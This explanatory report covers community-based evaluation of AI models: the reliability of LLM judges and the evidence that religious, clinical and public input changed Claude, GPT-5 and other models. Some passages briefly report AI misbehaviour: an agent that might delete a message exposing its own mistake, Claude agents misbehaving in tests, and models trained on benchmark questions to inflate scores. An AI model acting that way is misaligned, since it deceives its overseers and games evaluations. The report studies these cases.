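Eleven experts from six organisations joined online workshops on health, education and finance, where they rated a small selection of the models' answers and discussed their flaws. The health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened user may choose the remedy and delay the visit. A participant from Nagaland, in India's north-east, said the models kept recommending technology courses, though many young people there want to train in beauty and spa work.

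The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* makes the stronger claim that experts confirmed that a representative sample of the workers' evaluations matched expert judgment. But neither it nor Bhat and colleagues give a figure for that agreement. The workshops left out law, and they mainly used English answers, so they are weak support for grades in Assamese or Tamil. Having the same experts grade 200 of the answers the workers graded in each language, without seeing the workers' grades, would have measured the agreement.

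### AI agents grade essays on Islam

In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues had AI agents do almost all of the grading. They took the titles of 50 blog posts by Islamic scholars and had GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar each write an essay on every title. An agent built on OpenAI's o3, with tools to look up Qur'anic verses and search the web, scored the 150 essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Another agent compared the three essays on each title and picked the best and worst.

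GPT-4o averaged 3.90, Ansari 3.79 and Fanar 3.04. For Islamic accuracy alone, GPT-4o scored 3.93 and Ansari 3.68. But the agent that compared essays side by side chose Ansari's as the most accurate for 42 of the 50 titles. The study had no grades from scholars to settle this disagreement. The o3 agent and GPT-4o also both come from OpenAI, and Mushtaq and colleagues plan to add judges from other developers.

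The o3 agent was good at looking up sources. It noticed that an essay had cited the verse "There is no compulsion in religion" as 2:62 when it is 2:256. It was less consistent in handling disputed rulings. When an essay said that Islam does not explicitly forbid celebrating birthdays, the agent marked the claim as only partly confirmed, which costs points, because the website IslamQA forbids them. IslamQA follows the strict Salafi approach, while Egypt's official fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, permits birthday celebrations. The agent did note that Hanafis consider the animal sacrifice at Eid a duty, while most scholars only recommend it.

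One person reviewed the agents' output and found nothing to change. Mushtaq and colleagues call for a much stronger review, with a panel of three to five scholars from different schools, regions and specialisms for each prompt, and a way to measure their consensus and resolve disagreements. At 15 minutes an essay, each scholar would need about 38 hours to grade all 150, so time is a poor reason to do without the panel for a benchmark of this size. Elmahjub and Qadir, who both worked on the study, later had two experts in Islamic law check o3's grades for IslamicLegalBench.

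### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

Language models used as judges may make the same mistakes, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. If that text contains little about Maliki law, several judges may all reject a correct Maliki answer. The model being graded may have the same gap, and then the judges will also accept its mistakes.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent judges a panel is really worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

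effective number of judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers as judges of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The best judge scored 71.8% and the whole panel 72.0%. Weighting the votes with the Dawid–Skene model recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

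Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an answer counted as an error in this test can be a reasonable minority reading. This ambiguity matters less for community evaluation, where the aim is to predict what the community's graders would say.

Newer and more accurate judges do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors were even more common among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The models may share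 these errors because they share training, or because human graders follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. A community could fix the second problem by writing those conventions down.

Members of the Samiksha team looked for the same problem in their own data. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the pilot's paired comparisons and found a kappa of 0.445 between LLM judges but only 0.128 between the judges and human workers. Careless or divided workers might explain the low figure, because the pilot data don't measure how well two workers agreed with each other. The team therefore also used answers from *PARIKSHA*, an earlier evaluation of models in Indian languages in which three people graded each answer. The table gives the average correlations.

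| What they graded | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer makes things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether it meets checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

If the model judges and people applied the same standard and differed only by random error, the last column would be about as high as the other two. It is far lower for language and invented content, so the judges share a standard that people don't. Most of that gap disappears for checkable requirements. Averaging several judges' scores brought them closer to the judges' common view but no closer to people's.

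### The case for model judges

A language model judge that anyone can download will give the same grade next year if researchers keep the same version, prompt and settings. A panel of scholars will have lost members by then, and those who remain may have become stricter. If a model's score rises from 60 to 70 under a fixed judge, the rise is not due to a change in the graders. A developer can also run the judge overnight on every trial version of a model, more often than a council of elders could meet, while there is still time to fix a fault.

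In some subjects, model judges also grade nearly as well as another person would. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) had models answer riddles from 57 communities. Each model judge agreed with human graders on whether an answer was right with a kappa of about 0.8, close to the agreement between two people. A riddle, like a written ruling, has an answer that the judge can compare with the model's. The o3 judge in IslamicLegalBench applied an answer key about as the experts did. When scholars have already written the key, a model judge mostly checks answers against it, and the score still depends on the scholars' judgment.

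Judges can also help a panel choose which answers to read. In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided two judges, compared with about 3% of the rest. A panel could read every answer on which the judges split. It would also need to read a random sample of the others, because the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

### Checks before using the community's name

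The community's graders should first approve the rubric and grade a sample without seeing the judge model's grades. The sample needs enough answers from each school, language or denomination to report agreement for each one separately. At 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 400 answers, but about 8 for a school with only 50 of them.

A test of a model used as a judge also needs plenty of wrong answers. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 models judged feedback on faulty student programs. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of 96% and 25% grades a model whose answers are 90% correct. It would agree with a perfect grader 89% of the time while missing three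 errors in four. It would pass 94% of this model's answers, and 88% of the answers from a model that is right only 60% of the time.

Scholars can test a model judge with wrong answers made by altering good ones, for example by adding an invented hadith or swapping one school's ruling for another's. *JuICE* (2026) does something similar for culture, testing whether judges find the particular passages that people marked as errors. Scholars should also include some answers of their own, because a judge that marks down a rabbi's short, plain reply for not reading like a model's isn't ready to grade in the rabbi's place. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by models, but the judge rated GPT-5.2's far above the human ones.

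Researchers then need to compare the judge fairly with a person. In *EuroExec* (2026), a judge's scores correlated better with people's scores than people's scores did with one another, even though the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. Comparing a judge with the average of several graders also makes it look better than it is, because averaging removes some of the graders' random mistakes. In the last row of the table above, this would raise the judges' correlation from 0.42 to 0.52 and make them look better than people. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by setting one person aside and comparing both that person and the judge with the average of the other two. If the judge does as well as the person, it could reasonably serve as one of the graders.

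Padolsey warns in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that the order of the options and the wording of the prompt can change a judge's decision. Researchers can also test a judge by making small changes that should not matter, such as swapping the order of two answers or rewording the instructions, and counting how many verdicts change.

The human grades can also correct the final score:

share of good answers = (share the judge passed − pass rate for bad answers) / (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for bad answers)

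For the judge that passed 94% of answers, this gives (0.939 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.90, the true figure. But dividing by 0.21 magnifies sampling error almost fivefold, so the correction works much better for a judge that catches most mistakes.

A judge that passes these checks today may fail them when a new model writes in a different style. To recheck it, a scholar could grade 100 answers from each new release, which would take about eight hours at the lawyers' pace. The community should decide whether its name may be attached to the result, and whoever publishes the score should state who checked it. "Graded by a model; three Maliki scholars checked 200 answers and overruled 14 grades" would be much more informative to a reader in Morocco than "aligned with Islamic scholarship".

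## Which efforts have changed model behavior

A score that scholars have checked can help a mosque choose a chatbot, but it improves a chatbot only if the developer acts on it. Showing that a community changed a model requires identifying what the community contributed, identifying what the developer changed in response, and measuring the model's behaviour before and after. Few efforts meet all three requirements.

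| Effort | Community's contribution | Developer's change | Measured before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media's speech model | Language specialists found that it garbled the northern dialect | More recordings and new training | Yes |
| OpenAI's work with clinicians | Ideal replies, ratings and advice | An update to GPT-5 | Yes |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes by about 1,000 Americans | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Side-by-side test of the research model only |
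| Anthropic's reminder tool | A discussion with scholars | An experimental tool | Yes, but with no published figures |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | A survey of more than 1,000 people | Edits to its rules for models | No |
| An AI assistant in manufacturing | Users' knowledge of their work | None named | No |
| AllFaith | Questions and public expectations | None named | No |

Te Hiku built its model in-house, but most communities have to persuade a company that is free to ignore them.

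### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder whose team studies why the company's Claude models act as they do, began contacting religious thinkers in the fall of 2025. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that by May the company had met members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and philosophers. Anthropic hoped their ideas would inform the values it trains Claude to have, the behaviors it tests and the text of *Claude's Constitution*. The constitution is a detailed public description of how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses it in training, so a scholar who changed a sentence in it could plausibly change the model.

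Participants describe serious conversations with unclear results. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), the Notre Dame philosopher Meghan Sullivan recalls that staff explained the models in lay terms and the guests then responded. They discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for literacy lessons. Sullivan found Anthropic more rigorous about religion than other technology companies she had spoken to.

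Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a centre at Santa Clara University, attended a meeting in late March. He says in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that everyone there wanted to listen, but that it left the question of "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Jenna Nicholas, an investor and Baha'i, spent two days at Anthropic in April. Her 2026 Religion News Service essay, *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering*, describes a discussion of how wisdom traditions could help train a model to reduce loneliness, but does not mention any change to Claude that followed.

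Olah's team also wanted to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. At a dinner in April, Rabbi Mois Navon, an Orthodox scholar and former computer engineer, noticed that his hosts were "relating to it like a conscious being". The reporter, Elizabeth Dias, interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who took part in Anthropic's efforts. Many had arrived sceptical that a model could have feelings or awareness, and many left ready to take the idea seriously. These accounts contain much more evidence of how the meetings affected the guests than of how they affected Claude.

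Many participants had to sign nondisclosure agreements that barred them from revealing Anthropic's unpublished research. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such agreements, but a scholar who learned that Anthropic had tested their suggestion might be unable to say so until the company published the result. Outsiders therefore depend on Anthropic to tell them whether an idea from a meeting changed the model.

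### A tool that reminds Claude of its commitments

Anthropic has described one experiment that grew out of these discussions, specifically a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Much of the session was about how people help one another to become good. Someone under pressure to act against their values can turn to a mentor or sponsor as an outside conscience, and Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model.

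The researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it right before a consequential action, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. An AI agent might do this before deleting a message that revealed its own mistake. The researchers also built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, and in those experiments they found "markedly lower" rates of misaligned behaviour (acting against the developer's intentions) on several internal tests.

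This partly meets the standard. Anthropic identified the scholars' field but not the scholars, and did not say whether any released version of Claude has the tool. It gave no figures, so "markedly lower" could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The company was still working out how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect, and planned to share more results soon. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, which publishes such research, lists no study of the tool up to July 2026.

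A tool that makes Claude pause but returns no reminder would help separate the effect of the pause from that of the reminder. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 20% of test runs without any tool, 12% with the pause alone and 8% with both. The pause would then account for 8 points of the 12-point drop, and the reminder for the other 4. The scholars could still claim some credit for both effects, since the discussion with them prompted the experiment. They might also object that the tool is a poor copy of a mentor, because it only repeats commitments Claude is already supposed to have, whereas a mentor can point out something a person has overlooked.

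### Is it ethics-washing?

Some critics might suspect Anthropic of ethics-washing, in this case using religion to improve its reputation, but Green says the effort is sincere as far as he can tell. He argues that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence and that the company would find it hard to recover from the backlash. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, questions whether it makes sense to try to judge executives' sincerity. She suggests looking at whether their actions are ethical and what their business model encourages them to do.

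Véliz's approach is more useful for judging influence, because a company's sincerity doesn't determine whether it hears useful ideas or adopts them. Anthropic could largely answer the charge by publishing the main suggestions it received and marking which it had adopted, rejected or not yet tested. Its May post doesn't list the groups it consulted, so readers can't tell whether they included any Muslim jurists, for example.

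### Clinicians and ChatGPT

OpenAI published much more about its work with mental health clinicians. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped the company improve replies to people in distress. The clinicians wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the models' replies, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, its public rules for how models should behave, to state more explicitly that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress.

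OpenAI trained an updated version of GPT-5 and released it on October 3, 2025. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user but says it is there to add to the good things people offer, not to replace them.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the version from August 15. The table shows the addendum's scores converted to failure rates, and the last row averages nine categories largely unrelated to distress, such as hate speech and personal data.

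| Test | Failures in August | Failures in October | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Nine other categories | 19.6% | 14.6% | 26% |

The nine other categories give a rough idea of how much the model would have improved without the work on distress. If failures on the mental health test had also fallen by only 26%, the October rate would have been about 54% instead of 7.4%. Most of the improvement on that test is therefore probably due to something OpenAI did specifically about distress. Failures on the two self-harm tests also fell more than the general trend, but by a smaller margin.

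The two new tests exaggerate the improvement, though. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they contain few cases that only the newer model gets wrong. Language models also graded the replies. And OpenAI used the same written guides to good and bad replies to train the model and to track its progress, so a model could do well by learning to match the guides, including any errors in them.

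Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing the updated model's with those of earlier models. They found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 52% fewer on self-harm. The reductions for mental health and emotional reliance are much smaller than those measured automatically, but they are relative to the older GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the many other differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

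The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. If each had rejected 30%, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, which would put kappa between about 0.31 and 0.45. OpenAI acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply, but does not explain whose view it followed when they did. Clergy might have helped with some of the hard cases. A user who says that God speaks to them could be describing ordinary prayer or a psychotic episode, and a pastor from the user's church may be better than a psychiatrist at recognising ordinary prayer.

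OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its standard became 65% to 80% less common in everyday use. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can greatly affect the figures.

This work meets the standard of proof, although OpenAI made the measurements itself. It does not show how much the clinicians contributed, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained on guides its staff wrote without them.

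A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes more specific decisions that the experts helped make. ChatGPT can now use short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write such a note, how much of the earlier conversation may be relevant and how long the model should consider it. On tests that spanned several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

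But the follow-up gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and a hospital deciding whether to let patients use the chatbot would need to know which.

### Rules written with the public's help

Developers have also asked the general public what their models should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. For the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, researchers turned the widely supported rules into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other on a test of nine social categories, including religion and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

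The two models differed mainly in their constitutions, so the constitutions probably caused most of the difference in bias. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between an old model and a new one, which may differ in hundreds of ways. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its widely used Claude 3 models. It did not isolate how that principle affected Claude's answers.

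*Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before revising the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI also reported that its models had become better at following these rules. It attributed most of the improvement to better alignment training and some of it to changes in the rules. Changing the rules can raise measured compliance even if the model's answers stay the same. For example, if a rule forbids jokes about religion and a model makes them in 10% of its replies, those replies stop counting as violations when the rule is deleted.

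OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they disagreed. According to Longterm Wiki, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also released the survey data. Anthropic could publish a similar record of its meetings with religious thinkers.

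However, changing a rule does not guarantee that a model's answers will change. To check, OpenAI would also need to ask a model from before the change and one from after it the questions on which people disagreed. A later round could include this step, since in March 2026 OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company was investing in.

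Surveys of this size are also a poor substitute for community evaluation. A globally representative sample of 1,000 people would include about two Jews and three Sikhs. Their opinions could hardly affect the overall result, and perhaps none of them would know much about religious law.

### An assistant at work and a benchmark for faith

A workplace should be an easier setting for this kind of evaluation, because the users are close at hand and know the job. In *It Doesn't Know Anything About my Work*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues evaluated an AI assistant in manufacturing with the help of its users. They conclude that users' knowledge of their own work allows a more nuanced assessment, and that the results can inform repeated improvements to the system. Their abstract names no change to the assistant and reports no before-and-after measurements, so it supports a claim about better testing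 but leaves open whether the assistant's answers about their work improved. The same users could settle that by grading its answers again after an update.

The AllFaith benchmark has not yet led to any known change either. David Wingate, the academic lead of the consortium behind it, said on the Sinai and Synapses podcast that the group had not contacted the AI companies about its results because it wanted to finish the papers first. He had also not yet run the benchmark on the models released after the study. He has discussed Claude's constitution with Anthropic and given feedback on it, but does not know whether that will lead to anything.

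Wingate suspects that AI companies haven't thought much about religion, and he imagines that others, such as Portugal and Coca-Cola, are also asking them for better representation. But he sees a hopeful precedent in how companies responded when early models produced hostile text about Jews and Muslims. In 2021, Abubakar Abid and colleagues reported that GPT-3 completed the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" with something violent 66 times out of 100. Such findings caused controversy, and in Wingate's account the companies then worked on the problem until their models portrayed all religions much more favorably. He thinks nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, whom models still portray badly.

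Public complaints about GPT-3's violent completions could plausibly have led developers to reduce them, since companies have strong reasons to fix an embarrassing fault once it is public. But the evidence doesn't meet the standard of proof, because developers changed almost everything about their models between GPT-3 and the current ones. Later models would probably have produced fewer violent completions even if nobody had complained, though perhaps the drop would have been smaller.

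Wingate would also like religious leaders, psychologists and ethicists to agree on how a model should behave and then give a seal of approval to models that pass a test. A seal could give companies a commercial reason to respond. Gloo has tuned models that do well on its Christian rubric, but it wrote that rubric itself, so its results don't show that an outside community can get a developer to change its models.

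No major developer appears to have publicly said that it changed a general-purpose model because of any of the benchmarks for Islamic law, indigenous languages, traditional medicine or legal practice. The benchmarks may still have had some influence, since companies can use public tests without disclosing it. A community could ask a developer which tests it used and what it changed.

### Why a higher score on a newer model proves little

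If next year's models mention religion far more often on AllFaith's questions, that would not be enough to show that the benchmark changed them, because scores already vary for unrelated reasons. Grok came first when the consortium ran the test, although its developer, xAI, is not known for careful safeguards and could not have trained it for a benchmark that had not yet appeared. Chinese and freely downloadable models also did somewhat better than most of the leading commercial ones. Wingate suspects that the alignment stage of training explains the differences, but says it's hard to know because companies don't disclose enough about how they train their models.

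Developers also make many changes at once. In another post from May 2026, Anthropic concluded that earlier Claude models had misbehaved when tested as agents mainly because of a gap in their safety training. The training consisted largely of ordinary chats and included no examples of a model using tools. Filling such a gap can reduce misbehaviour by itself, so it could explain any improvement in Claude's behaviour between 2025 and 2026 just as well as comments from a rabbi or a neuroscientist at a meeting.

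Developers may also train on a published benchmark's questions, deliberately or by accident. The model can then learn to mention a pastor in reply to one question about grief but leave religion out of its reply to a slightly different one. Longer answers can also raise a model's score, because they mention more of everything and AllFaith gives full credit for a single mention of religion.

The consortium could separate some of these causes by testing an old and a new model at the same time, with the same judge, on both published and new questions. It could also count how often the models' answers mention a subject nobody has campaigned for, such as philosophy. The figures below are invented.

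| Share of answers that mention | Older model | Newer model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, on published questions | 7% | 25% | 18 |
| Religion, on new questions | 7% | 12% | 5 |
| Philosophy, on new questions | 10% | 15% | 5 |

The benchmark score has more than tripled, but on new questions mentions of religion rose by 5 points, no more than mentions of philosophy. That rise may only mean that the newer model writes longer answers. The other 13 points of the benchmark's 18-point rise are specific to the published questions, which suggests that the developer trained on them. Believers who ask their own questions would see little of the improvement. If mentions of religion had also risen by 18 points on new questions, while philosophy stayed at 10%, it would be likely that the developer had changed how the model handles religion.

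Even that would not show why the developer made the change. A religious customer might have asked for it, or its staff might have read a newspaper article about the conversion study. To measure a community's influence directly, a developer can train two versions of a model that are identical except for the community's contribution, as Anthropic did in 2023 with the public's constitution. This would be expensive with the largest models, but a developer could start with a small one and have the scholars who supplied the material grade both versions without knowing which was which.
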